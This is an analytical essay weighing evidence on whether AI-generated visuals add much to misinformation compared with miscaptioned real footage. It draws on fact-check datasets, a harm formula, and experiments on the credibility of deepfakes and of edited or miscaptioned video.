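The study is part of SIMODS, a project led by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback. The researchers gathered about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. On most platforms, they searched for around 100 keywords per language about the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half the keywords were neutral, such as "migrants", and the rest were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". After a language model removed irrelevant posts, the researchers drew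 500 posts for each platform in each country. Professional fact-checkers decided which of these contained misinformation, then checked those for AI-generated images or video.

The study found generated visuals in 24% of misinformation posts on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X and 2.6% on Instagram. It found none on LinkedIn. Misinformation made up about 25% of the posts on these topics on TikTok and 12% on YouTube, leaving aside abusive and borderline posts. Misinformation with generated visuals was therefore around 6% of what TikTok users saw on these topics and a little over 2% of what YouTube users saw.

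As with EDMO, the denominator includes text. TikTok and YouTube carry only video, whereas many misleading posts on X and Facebook have no picture, which explains part of the gap between platforms. The figure for X is also imprecise because it represents fewer than ten posts. The sample had at most 2,000 posts, about 11% of them contained misinformation, and 4.4% of those were AI-generated. The fact-checkers judged by eye whether something was AI-generated, so they probably missed some of the better fakes, and they didn't try to identify AI-written text.

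Health accounted for 57% of the AI-generated misinformation on TikTok and 61% on YouTube, whereas most discussion of deepfakes focuses on war footage and political pictures. In one video, an invented "Dr. Isabela Navarro", with a white coat and fake diplomas, claims that honey raises testosterone. The video had 61,700 views, and the channel posts only AI-generated videos of her.

A video of a human health influencer making the same claim to a camera is authentic footage of someone saying something false, so it isn't generated, edited or miscaptioned. Much of the misinformation on TikTok and YouTube may be of this kind, since the most common false story in the whole sample was that diet or natural remedies can treat major diseases. SIMODS recorded only whether visuals were AI-generated, so the 76% or 81% that wasn't generated on these two platforms can't be treated as the share that was miscaptioned.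 Generated videos could even outnumber miscaptioned ones there.

### Two wars with Iran

Wars produce a lot of false footage quickly, and Israel and Iran have fought two since mid-2025. The counts from the two wars were made with different methods and are easy to misinterpret.

The Israeli Internet Association collected 592 fact-checks about the 12-day war of June 2025, by 50 organisations from 23 countries, in 17 languages. According to The Jerusalem Post, more than 70% of the false content was real material shown out of context, and about a fifth was AI-generated. Video made up 84% of the items and text only 3%, so including text barely lowers the AI share. Much of the real material was old. People passed off footage of Chinese firefighters training in 2015 as an Iranian strike on Haifa's oil refineries, and a picture of a Chinese hotel that burned in 2009 as the result of a missile hitting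 Tel Aviv.

About 72% of all the false content mainly helped Iran, compared with 90% of the AI-generated items. Those items included depictions of an Israeli soldier begging for mercy and a downed Israeli F-35 fighter. Old footage of a burning building is easier to find than old footage of either of these.

The main weakness is again that the data count fact-checks, so one popular video can appear many times. The mix of organisations also matters. Misbar, based in Jordan, contributed 134 of the 592 checks, and the two Israeli groups together contributed 58. In the newspaper's figures, about a fifth of the content was AI-generated but only 15% was "entirely fabricated", possibly because some of the AI items combined real and generated elements.

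Brookings, an American think tank, counted more than 5,000 Community Notes mentioning AI from the first weeks of the war that began in February 2026. Such notes made up 7–8% of all notes on X, compared with 1.5% around the US election of 2024. This roughly fivefold increase in about a year and a half is the clearest sign in these datasets that AI has become a bigger part of disputes about what is real.

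The Israeli figure is a share of false content about one war, nearly all of it visual, while the Brookings figure is a share of all notes on X, on every subject, including notes on posts without pictures. The two figures therefore don't show that AI's share fell from a fifth in the first war to a twelfth in the second. The Brookings figure had been at 7–8% for about two months, so the increase began before the war, with surges after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney and the killings in Minneapolis.

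Brookings's keyword search could both overcount and undercount notes about AI-generated content. Its terms included "bot", "Gemini" and "deepfake", so it would count a note that called an account a bot or wrongly dismissed real footage as AI. Brookings cautions that a mention of AI doesn't mean anyone used it, and suspects that some of these notes reflect the liar's dividend. The search could also miss relevant notes, since around 40% of the notes on AI-generated images in CONVEX contain no explicit reference to AI.

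EDMO's figures allow a better, though indirect, comparison with June 2025. EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) reported that 665 of the 1,690 articles in March 2026 were about the war and that 338 articles, on any subject, dealt with AI content. If AI's share of the other 1,025 articles was between April's 14% and February's 17%, about 165 to 190 of the war articles, or 25–29%, dealt with AI content. That would be somewhat more than the fifth in the first war. The estimate depends on the assumption about the other articles, and the organisations behind the two counts only partly overlap. Still, it suggests that AI's share rose moderately between the two wars and that generated footage did not become dominant, which fits Full Fact's early tally, in which miscaptioned videos were more common.

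### Why the figures differ

X is the clearest example of how much the results depend on the denominator, because three of the studies cover it. In SIMODS, 4.4% of misinformation posts on X contained AI-generated visuals; in the Brookings analysis, 7–8% of all notes mentioned AI; and in CONVEX, about 14% of image and video notes concerned AI-generated media. SIMODS and Brookings include text posts, whereas CONVEX excludes them. Dividing the AI-generated items behind the 14% by the 1.8 million notes the CONVEX researchers started from gives 1.2%. That estimate is too low, because their keyword filter and deleted posts removed some items.

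Who selects the items matters as much. In April 2026, AI content accounted for 14% of EDMO's articles. For the same month, ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found AI in 291 of 867 fact-checked claims from around the world, or 34%. The website describes its claims as a sample meant to give a general idea, so its figure deserves less weight than EDMO's. But if a collection includes more viral pictures, or more claims from countries where generated content is more popular, its AI share could well be double the European one even if all the labels are correct.

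Fact-checkers' methods also favour miscaptioned media. They usually expose an old photograph with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies online. In AMMeBa, nearly every fact-check that mentions such a search reports that it succeeded, and Dufour and colleagues suspect that failures go unreported. If fact-checkers sometimes give up on a picture whose origin they can't find, the published record will underrepresent generated images, which have no original to find. The enthusiasm captured by the Hype Index has the opposite effect, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

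AMMeBa and CONVEX also define their categories differently. Suppose someone edits a picture as a joke and someone else reposts it as real. AMMeBa mainly labels this context manipulation, because the image has lost its satirical context. CONVEX, which gives each image only one label, could easily class it as edited media. This may partly explain why as many as 23% of the images in CONVEX are edited, while content manipulations of every sort came last in AMMeBa. Generated jokes that lose their context raise the same problem, which is likely to grow as people make more of them.

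### Where miscaptioned media still leads

The premise is well supported for X up to January 2026. Miscaptioned images outnumbered AI-generated ones by nearly four to one, and miscaptioned videos outnumbered AI-generated ones by almost six to one. Neither labelling errors nor virality comes close to closing these gaps. The premise is also well supported for the June 2025 war, where real material shown out of context outnumbered AI-generated material by more than three to one. For English-language fact-checks, it was true up to late 2023, but AMMeBa doesn't cover the years since.

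On X, AI-generated media is probably catching up with miscaptioned media. AI-generated images and videos have been increasing for years while edited media has not, and the Brookings figures suggest the same trend continued into 2026. The pace is less clear, because miscaptioned posts may have increased too. In Europe, the share of fact-checks involving AI-generated content rose by about eight percentage points from October to January, then lost most of that gain. If the rise had continued at the same rate, the share would have reached about a third by June, more than twice the actual figure.

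The data can't settle the matter for TikTok and YouTube, where SIMODS found the highest AI shares. Nor can they settle it for the second war with Iran, for which there is an estimate of the AI share but no full count of miscaptioned footage. Elections and large countries outside Europe are also poorly covered. Indian fact-checkers contributed to AMMeBa and to the Israeli collection, but neither gives a separate result for India. CONVEX, SIMODS and the EDMO figures end before the US midterm elections of November 2026.

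## From counts of false items to harm

Miscaptioned media outnumbered AI-generated media by about five to one in the notes on X that Chrysidis and colleagues analysed. The argument that better generators add little has a second premise, that counts like this track harm. But a misleading post does harm only if someone sees it, believes it and then acts in a way that hurts somebody. A person who sees a fake video of a burning hotel might recognise it as fake, believe it and do nothing, or believe it and cancel a holiday.

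The total harm from a set of misleading items can be written as a sum over types of media:

harm = Σₘ (Nₘ × Vₘ × Bₘ × Cₘ)

m is a type of media, such as miscaptioned, edited or synthetic, and Σ sums over all types. N is the number of items of that type, V is the average number of views per item, and B is the average change in belief per view, for instance the fraction of viewers who come to believe the claim. C is the average harm caused by what people do as a result of each change in belief.

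Counts of items measure only N, but they track harm if V × B × C is about the same for every type. Given the five-to-one ratio on X, AI-generated media would do as much harm in total as miscaptioned media if each item did about five times as much. Because the terms multiply, this would happen if AI-generated posts had about 1.7 times the views, changed beliefs 1.7 times as much per view and led to 1.7 times the harm per changed belief.

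### How selection bends the counts

Even N is uncertain, because fact-checkers may catch some types of media more often than others. Suppose that 20 of 100 fact-checks concern generated media. If fact-checkers catch generated fakes half as often as other items, those 20 stand for 40, compared with 80 others, and the true share is 40/120, or 33%. If they catch generated fakes twice as often, the 20 stand for only 10, and the true share is 10/90, or 11%. In general, if f is the share among fact-checks and r is the chance of catching a generated item relative to any other, then

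true share = (f/r) / (f/r + 1 − f)

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), a study by Full Fact and the University of Westminster, reports that confirmed or suspected AI content featured in 24% of Full Fact's checks between January 2025 and March 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. Correcting the 24% with the same two assumptions about r would give a true share of 39% or 14%. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports that, even after this rise, Full Fact concluded in June 2026 that misleading use of genuine information was more common than outright fabrication.

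Some biases inflate the AI share. Full Fact's 24% includes cases where AI was only a possibility. Crude fakes are also easy to catch. Visual or audio glitches revealed the AI content in 68 of the 112 checks that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied. Better detection tools can raise the measured share even if the number of fakes stays the same. In 13 of the 112 checks, fact-checkers found a Google watermark that only the company's SynthID detector could reveal.

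Other biases lower the count of synthetic media. Full Fact doesn't publish every inconclusive investigation, and investigations of audio are often inconclusive because experts can't always tell a cloned voice from a skilled impersonator. Researchers also have little access to encrypted messaging apps. Overall, the counts probably understate synthetic media, especially audio and the most polished fakes, although they may well overstate crude pictures on public platforms. An undercount of polished fakes would distort estimates of harm more than estimates of numbers, since viewers are more likely to believe a fake that nobody has exposed. But undercounting alone would reverse the order on X only if note-writers caught AI-generated posts just a fifth as often as miscaptioned ones.

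### Vaccine stories that fact-checkers didn't flag

Some harmful content never enters the counts because it isn't false. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured the effect of such content in a 2024 *Science* study of COVID-19 vaccine stories on Facebook. They reasoned that content can change behaviour widely only if many people see it and it influences those who do, according to a report by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. So they estimated exposure and persuasion separately, then combined the estimates.

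VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two survey experiments that measured persuasion. In the first, 8,603 Americans answered questions about their willingness to take a vaccine before and after seeing either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing one piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. In the second, 10,122 people went through the same procedure with 90 widely shared articles, and separate raters scored the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and surprise. The only quality that consistently predicted the effect on intentions was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. After allowing for that, the researchers found no significant effect of whether a headline was false.

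In the second stage, the researchers applied these results to the 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated widely on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. They used ratings and language-processing software to predict how persuasive each link was, then combined the predictions with Facebook's data on views. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that the links had 2.7 billion views, and that links flagged as misinformation by fact-checkers accounted for 0.3% of those views.

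Flagged links were more persuasive per view, but far more people saw unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine. The unflagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, compared with 0.05 points for flagged links, a 46-fold difference. The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The article acknowledged the cause of death was uncertain, but many people would have seen only the headline.

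The study undermines the premise that counts track harm, because counting flagged links would have missed almost all of the estimated damage. It still supports the wider argument, because it suggests that accurate material can mislead people on a large scale. Campaigns can exploit such material too. Lee, Booth and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation is not about Bad Facts*, found that far-right and fringe groups online advanced their narratives by sharing accurate articles from established news outlets, selecting only those that suited their views.

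However, the vaccine study didn't compare real and synthetic media. Its flagged category included out-of-context stories as well as false ones, and its data came from early 2021, before good generators were widely available. It covered links but not the photos and videos that people post directly. The most harmful stories came from newspapers with huge audiences, which most deception campaigns lack. Flagged links might have done more damage if Facebook hadn't reduced their distribution.

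The estimates also don't measure harm. The experiments measured intentions straight after a single exposure, and the researchers extrapolated from 130 headlines to thousands. Their exploratory estimate was that about three million more Americans would have taken the vaccine if Facebook users hadn't seen the sceptical content. Other experiments have found quite different effects. In one from September 2020, summarised by The Communication Initiative, misinformation reduced vaccination intent by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 in the US among people who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine. That is about four times the 1.5 points in Allen's experiment, but the earlier experiment compared misinformation with factual information instead of a neutral post.

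### The potential harm of 112 AI-related items

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues tried to judge harm item by item. They took 112 Full Fact articles about content that may have involved AI and put each item through a series of questions. They counted an item as potentially harmful only if it passed every one and earlier research had linked similar claims to similar harm.

| Question | Items that failed | Example of an item that failed |
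|---|---|---|
| Does it give people a substantively false understanding? | 17 | An AI picture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in American custody, where he really was |
| Would acting on it have serious consequences? | 19 | A fake picture of Rishi Sunak, a former prime minister, in a hospital bed |
| Do enough people believe it? | 24 | A video of a cruise ship dumping sewage, which had 1.8 million views but met overwhelming scepticism |
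| Do believers have the ability and motive to act? | 6 | A picture of Dubai's Burj Khalifa on fire, which locals knew was false |

Of the 112 items, 66 had little or no potential for specific harm and 46 had some. The study classes 94 as substantively false or misleading, which leaves 18 that were only narrowly inaccurate, although the breakdown gives 17.

The 46 included an AI-generated picture of masked men with axes in a Birmingham hospital. Elon Musk shared it, it had more than 1.7 million views, and the researchers thought it could contribute to unrest. Another was a fake BBC article that reported the arrest of the financial expert Martin Lewis and promoted a cryptocurrency platform. Some people who responded seemed ready to sign up. But "potential" means only that the conditions for harm were present. The researchers thought a fake picture of a man injured in the Bondi Beach attack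 could have triggered enough abuse to affect his health, but they found no evidence that it had.

View counts were a poor guide to how harmful an item could be. Twenty-two items had at least a million views, and more than half had little or no potential for harm. A fake video of the Conservative MP George Freeman announcing his defection to Reform UK had only about 2,000 views, yet the matter came up at Prime Minister's Questions.

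The study has no comparison group of miscaptioned items, which is its biggest limitation for comparing types of media. It found potential for harm in 41% of AI-related items, but the figure for miscaptioned items could be 20% or 60%, and the study can't show which type more often has potential for harm. It also rates each item only as yes or no, so a small scam counts the same as a riot. The 41% is a poor estimate for AI-generated content in general because fact-checkers chose the original items for their news value and possible effects.

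Not all 112 items were definitely synthetic either. Full Fact was certain that AI was involved in 33 cases and almost certain in another 13. For the other 66, it used weaker terms such as "likely" or "possible", or didn't assess the likelihood at all. These totals, 46 and 66, happen to match the numbers of items with and without potential for harm, but the groups are different. The Maduro picture, for instance, was certainly artificial but failed the first question.

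### Whether online misinformation has large effects

If misinformation hardly changes what people do, the share that AI produces matters much less. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that public debate greatly exaggerates how much false content people see and how much it affects them. They criticise exposure figures that leave out how much content people saw in total. For example, Facebook reported that posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency reached up to 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but those posts made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Exposure is also concentrated in a small minority. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian influence accounts. Researchers found no link between exposure to these accounts and changes in voters' attitudes or behaviour.

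*Nature* published this article on the same day as a commentary that took almost the opposite view. As Scientific American noted, the commentary called online misinformation an even bigger threat to democracy than people think. *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (2024) later replied to the sceptics in more detail, arguing that misinformation is not rare under a reasonably inclusive definition and that it has causal effects on important beliefs and behaviours.

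In the vaccine study, the estimated effect of misinformation depends heavily on how it is defined. The effect is tiny if only flagged links count, as the sceptics would expect, but far larger if misleading but accurate stories count too. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that most exposure studies classify whole websites as trustworthy or not, and lack data on what people see inside social media apps. Such studies can easily miss a misleading headline from a reputable newspaper or a fake video on TikTok. Much of Budak and colleagues' evidence also predates realistic video generators and comes from the United States and Western Europe. They expect people elsewhere to see more false content.

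The other disagreement is about whether changed beliefs lead to action. Adams (2023), in *(Why) is misinformation a problem?*, argues that researchers haven't established a causal link between beliefs and aberrant behaviour. *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* (2025) describes some experiments in which brief exposure made false claims seem more accurate even a week later, and others in which it didn't change behaviour. Finding no effect after one exposure doesn't rule out an effect from years of repetition, which is much harder to measure. Researchers also can't infer the effects of misinformation from how common it is. *Disagreement as a way to study misinformation and its effects* (2024) points out that people can hold false beliefs without ever having seen misinformation.

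For most campaigns that try to shift public opinion in Western democracies, the sceptics have the better evidence on exposure. If exposure is as low as they say, a rise in the synthetic share of misinformation would matter little for average opinion. But an average over all users can almost completely hide harm concentrated in a small group. Budak and colleagues think the risk of real-world harm is greatest among the few people who consume a lot of false and extreme content, and they want researchers to measure exposure in those groups.

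### Why rare items can dominate

Each term in the harm formula can vary enormously between items, so an item that is extreme in just one term can outweigh thousands of others. In the vaccine study, the average link had about 200,000 views, while the Chicago Tribune article had around 270 times as many. It was one of 13,206 links but received 2% of all the views.

Consequences can vary even more than view counts. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues give the example of "Pizzagate", a conspiracy theory about a child sex ring at a restaurant in Washington. Hundreds of thousands of Americans believed it, but only one attacked the restaurant. In that case, a large audience made it more likely that the claim would reach someone prepared to act. In South Africa, very few people had heard of a biologist's false theory that HIV doesn't cause AIDS, but President Thabo Mbeki had, and he changed the country's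 health policy because of it, with disastrous results.

Small samples usually miss rare items that do much of the harm. If one misleading item in 10,000 did half of all the harm, a random sample of 112 would have about a 1% chance of including it. The other 99% of samples would make misinformation look half as harmful as it was.

This reasoning doesn't give synthetic media special importance. Neither Pizzagate nor Mbeki's decision required a fabricated picture, but generated media can also persuade one powerful person. In December 2025, Turkey Today reported that an AI-generated video about a coup in France had led an African leader to contact President Emmanuel Macron. Fraud produces such cases more regularly, because a scam can succeed with one victim, and some scams depend on imitating a particular person. The premise that counts track harm is therefore weakest for campaigns that need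 to convince only a few people. In those campaigns, a type of media that makes up a seventh of the items could cause almost none of the harm or most of it.

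## Whether real footage can replace generated footage

Synthetic media could make up a small share of misleading posts and still cause much of the harm if nothing else could replace it. According to the premise about substitutes, though, real or edited material would have served campaigns about as well. This is most plausible for mass persuasion, where a campaign wants many people to believe something and usually doesn't need to imitate a particular person.

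To work "about as well" as generated footage, a full substitute must have about the same effect on the audience at a similar cost. The effect depends on how many people notice the post, believe it and share it before a correction appears. A free clip from an old war is a poor substitute if viewers don't believe it or someone exposes it within minutes. Generated footage should be compared with the campaign's best alternative, which might be an edited picture or a hired actor rather than old footage.

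### 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections

The best-known evidence on cost is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They reviewed every entry in WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI to make political content during elections worldwide in 2024.

They first judged whether each use was meant to deceive. They counted a fabricated clip of a candidate saying something they never said as deceptive, but not parodies, speeches that candidates openly translated with AI, or chatbots' wrong answers to genuine questions. Half of the cases (39 of 78) showed no deceptive intent. Candidates or their supporters had used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they seemed to want better campaign material rather than to mislead.

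For each of the other 39 cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, for example by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. The estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database, which WIRED had wrongly listed as AI-generated, featured a hired actor. Another case was the robocall that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. It played a fixed recording, so an impersonator could have made it about as easily.

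Kapoor and Narayanan also cite counts of "cheap fakes", Paris and Donovan's (2019) term for fakes made with Photoshop, lookalikes, changes of speed or a false context. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI-generated items about the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one.

The review has weaknesses as a test of the premise. It includes only known cases, so it would miss any fake that nobody recognised, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the database may have gaps. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, though it started in September 2023. The campaigns also relied on 2024 tools, and a competent editor could match much of what those tools could make. A review of 2026 campaigns might include more scenes that an editor would find difficult to make.

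The costs are estimates too, since nobody hired the editors and actors. A few hundred dollars per item is trivial for a political party making one video, but not for a lone supporter who posts ten pictures a day. Hiring someone takes time, and the person may refuse or talk to a journalist. The cost estimates also don't show that the copy would have persuaded as many people.

Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams that used fake videos of politicians. Kapoor and Narayanan treat scams as a separate problem, partly because more sophisticated videos could make them more convincing. For the other 35 cases, which were political, they make a good case that the campaigns could have afforded to work without AI. But many of the replacements they propose are new fabrications by human performers, so their review doesn't show that old footage would have been enough.

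### Experiments that compare formats

Experiments can test whether the form of a falsehood matters by showing it to randomly chosen groups in different forms. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor, then compared them with text and audio versions. Gaskell's *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* reports that invented scandals about the American politician Elizabeth Warren deceived 42% of participants as video, 44% as audio and 42% as text. The deepfakes made people think worse of their target, but Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes this effect as similar to that of other fake news and attack advertisements.

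These results suggest that a deepfake added little to a bare headline, so the campaign might not need a picture at all. But the comparison didn't include miscaptioned footage, and the deepfakes are old. Nieman Lab covered a preprint soon after the 2020 US election, when convincing deepfakes were still hard to make.

*Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (2024), by the communication researcher Michael Hameleers, reports two experiments, one with edited political videos and one with deepfakes. Participants found the deepfakes less credible than edited videos with a similar anti-immigration message. They found neither kind more credible than the same disinformation in text.

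Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) test the premise most closely in *Beyond Credibility*. In spring 2023, they showed each of 802 Austrians one of four versions of a Facebook post with a short video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The authentic version showed her talking about Christian values in Europe, with an accurate caption. The miscaptioned version used the same video with a caption claiming she had admitted that only Christian refugees from Ukraine were welcome. The edited version added her own words from other interviews. In the deepfake, a voice imitator spoke an invented statement and the app Reface matched von der Leyen's lips to it.

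| Version | Loss of credibility compared with authentic video (Cohen's d) | Belief that she favours Christian refugees (1–7) | View of her integrity (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | – | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Miscaptioned | 0.26 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Edited | 0.31 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 0.63 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

The deepfake was clearly the least credible version, including in direct comparisons with the miscaptioned video (Cohen's d = 0.39) and the edited one (d = 0.32). Cohen's d is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

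Belief in the false claim followed a different order. The edited video raised it most, by 0.78 points over the authentic version, compared with 0.54 for the deepfake and 0.40 for the miscaptioned video. Only the increases from the edited video and the deepfake were statistically significant, but the miscaptioned video didn't differ significantly from the deepfake. The edited video was therefore a good substitute for the deepfake in this experiment. A false caption alone may have been slightly less effective, but the sample was too small to tell. No version changed the three other false beliefs the researchers asked about, such as that most EU politicians oppose admitting Muslim refugees.

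However, only the deepfake significantly worsened people's view of von der Leyen, even though they found it the least believable. PsyPost describes another study by Hameleers and colleagues in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even when viewers realised they were fake. Credibility ratings can therefore understate a generated video's effect, at least when the aim is to discredit someone.

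*Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) compared text, AI-generated still images and miscaptioned real videos among 982 Americans in December 2023. Participants read mock news articles with two false claims, that a missile had hit the missing airliner MH370 and that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky had made a peace deal. The format made no difference to the credibility of the MH370 story. For the peace deal, the miscaptioned video was more credible and engaging than text, but its lead over the AI image was smaller or marginal. Some of that lead may come from the medium, since the real footage was video and the AI image was a still. Plausible footage for the peace deal was also easy to find, because both presidents have often appeared on camera.

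### Realism and fit

Older deepfakes may have been unpersuasive simply because they looked wrong. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, tested how belief varies with image quality. From a Reddit forum, they took 20 photograph-like images made with the generator Midjourney and wrote a false headline for each, on subjects such as animals, accidents and natural disasters. They mixed these with 20 true headlines that had real photographs. The 212 American participants rated from 0 to 10 how realistic each image was, how much evidence it gave for the headline, and how much they believed the headline.

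For the false headlines, each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 points more belief, and each extra point of evidence with 0.29. Belief did not vary with how surprising the image was. The study supports the concern that more lifelike generators will mislead more people, but it is correlational. The researchers wrote the headlines to match the images, so the less realistic images may have been paired with less plausible stories.

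The realism and evidence ratings also have different implications for whether real photographs can replace generated ones. A real photograph is already fully realistic, so greater realism helps generated images catch up with miscaptioned photographs but not necessarily overtake them. A generator could do better on evidence, because it can produce exactly what the headline describes, while a campaign using old photographs is limited to what was photographed. Every false headline in Guo and colleagues' experiment had an AI image, so the study can't show how large that advantage is.

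*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports an April 2025 online survey in which 1,354 people from the US and the EU judged posts that had actually circulated, taken from fact-checking sites. The study's statistical model implies that a typical participant rejected about 86% of the false claims with AI images but about 70% of those with human-made images. The comparison is rough, and the researchers don't interpret the difference, because the two sets of posts made different claims and some participants saw labels on the AI images. Still, the difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI images had a large general advantage over human-made ones at that time.

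None of these format comparisons used a video generator from 2025 or 2026. Experiments with newer models mostly test whether people can recognise generated clips, rather than whether they believe a claim. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real. Participants judged 57% of the clips from Google's Veo 3 to be real, compared with 64% of the genuine clips. They recognised real nature footage only about half the time. The study used only six Veo 3 clips, chosen for quality, so the exact figure means little.

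Generated speakers were easier to spot in a larger collection, *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), which used seven modern video models to make clips of people speaking in public. Viewers judged 47% of the generated clips to be real, compared with 76% of the genuine ones. For scenes without faces, *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people and found the same gaze patterns for real and generated videos.

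Given these results, the older experiments are a weak guide to how much credibility a campaign loses today by using a generated clip. That loss has probably shrunk a lot for landscapes and explosions, and less for people talking to a camera. Better generators don't make real footage a worse substitute where suitable footage exists, because even a perfect generator would only match its appearance.

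### Strengths and weaknesses of miscaptioned media

A miscaptioned picture passes forensic checks because the file is authentic. It has no AI watermark and no traces of generation or editing for a detector to find. It also costs almost nothing. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes an authentic photograph as an unusually effective way to convey a false claim because it lends the claim legitimacy. According to earlier research cited there, a written rebuttal makes an illustrated falsehood less credible but doesn't remove the advantage the picture gave it.

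The first weakness of reused footage is that a reverse image search can often find the original, and an earlier date almost proves that the picture doesn't show today's event. With a generated clip, fact-checkers have to rely on visual errors, watermarks or evidence about the event itself.

On X, neither miscaptioned nor AI-generated video currently has a decisive advantage in avoiding Community Notes. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated videos got their first note after a median of 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for miscaptioned ones. But raters reached agreement on a note for 36.2% of AI-generated videos and only 29.5% of miscaptioned ones. This may be because current generators leave visible errors that people of any political view can recognise, in which case better generators would reduce the difference.

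The other weakness is that suitable footage must already exist. Hameleers found in *The visual nature of information warfare* that fact-checked war visuals from many countries consisted mainly of existing footage with a false time or place, or fiction presented as fact. War suits this method because there is so much old footage of it. A campaign that needs a certain uniform, a recognisable building and the right weather in the same shot has far less to choose from.

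### An explosion, a crowd, a satellite image and an atrocity

Real footage can replace generated footage most easily when the scene is a distant explosion. In October 2026, when anyone could generate such a clip, Full Fact's *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel* (2026) covered real footage of another old fire. The same month, Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of 'US strikes on Iran'* (2026) described a video that combined clips from Lebanon and Gaza with fake content. Whoever assembled it apparently treated real and fake clips as interchangeable, and they nearly are for an audience that sees only flames and smoke.

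Replacing generated footage with real footage is slightly harder when the post names a specific target. At the end of August 2026, President Trump claimed that the oil hub on Iran's Kharg Island had been destroyed and posted a video of explosions. Reuters found that the video was most likely AI-generated, according to UNN's *Trump claimed the destruction of Iran's oil hub on Kharg Island* (2026). Walker (2026), in *Trump Shares AI Video*, noted that it wasn't clear whether Trump believed the video was real. If he had instead posted old footage of another oil fire, people who know the island might have noticed the wrong coastline, but most of his followers would not have. The post reached its audience because Trump shared it, not because of the video's quality.

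If a campaign only wants to show that many people came to a rally, it can use a photograph of any large crowd. Showing that the crowd belongs to a particular group takes more effort. In 2024, Trump shared AI-generated pictures of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, which suggested that many fans of the singer Taylor Swift supported him. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that his campaign could have added the slogan in Photoshop or handed out free T-shirts at a rally, and that two of the pictures he shared showed a real supporter wearing one. The campaign could still have replaced the generated pictures, but one real supporter is weaker evidence than a crowd of them, and editing a dozen shirts convincingly takes more work than typing a request.

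Generated satellite images of damage are harder to replace with real images and false captions, because each one has to show a particular site. A real picture of the site from before the attack shows no damage, and a picture of damage elsewhere has the wrong roads and buildings. Editing solves much of this problem. The fake picture of Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery was made with only a real image and some copied smoke. Generators make the work easier for people who can't edit, and they can invent new features on the ground. *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026), by the mapping company Soar Atlas, gives the example of a viral AI image of decoy planes painted on the ground, though a skilled editor could have drawn those too.

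The audience matters more for satellite pictures than for the other scenes. Few people who saw the Tehran Times post about the radar in Qatar could have told that its "before" picture showed a base in another country. Analysts and journalists can compare the layout with public maps, so they quickly catch a miscaptioned picture. A careful edit or a good generated image of the correct site would fool them for longer, particularly if satellite companies restrict new pictures of the area.

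Of the four cases, an atrocity with no footage is the hardest to illustrate with real footage from elsewhere. Pictures of dead civilians exist from many wars, and strangers can rarely identify the victims, so a campaign that claims only that a massacre happened has plenty of material. It has much less if the picture must also show a particular village or who was responsible. Before AI generators, the alternative was to stage the scene, which requires actors and uniforms and leaves witnesses.

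A related case is the series of AI videos of weeping Ukrainian soldiers. AFP Fact Check looked at more than 70 accounts that shared such material in German, French, Polish and Slovak. One clip shows lines of men with Ukrainian colours on their uniforms, crying in muddy fields and holding their heads in surrender. Some real footage of frightened or captured soldiers must exist, but a campaign could hardly find a steady supply of scenes like this one. Real footage is a much weaker substitute here because a single old clip might have conveyed the same despair, but not the impression of dozens of apparently separate events.

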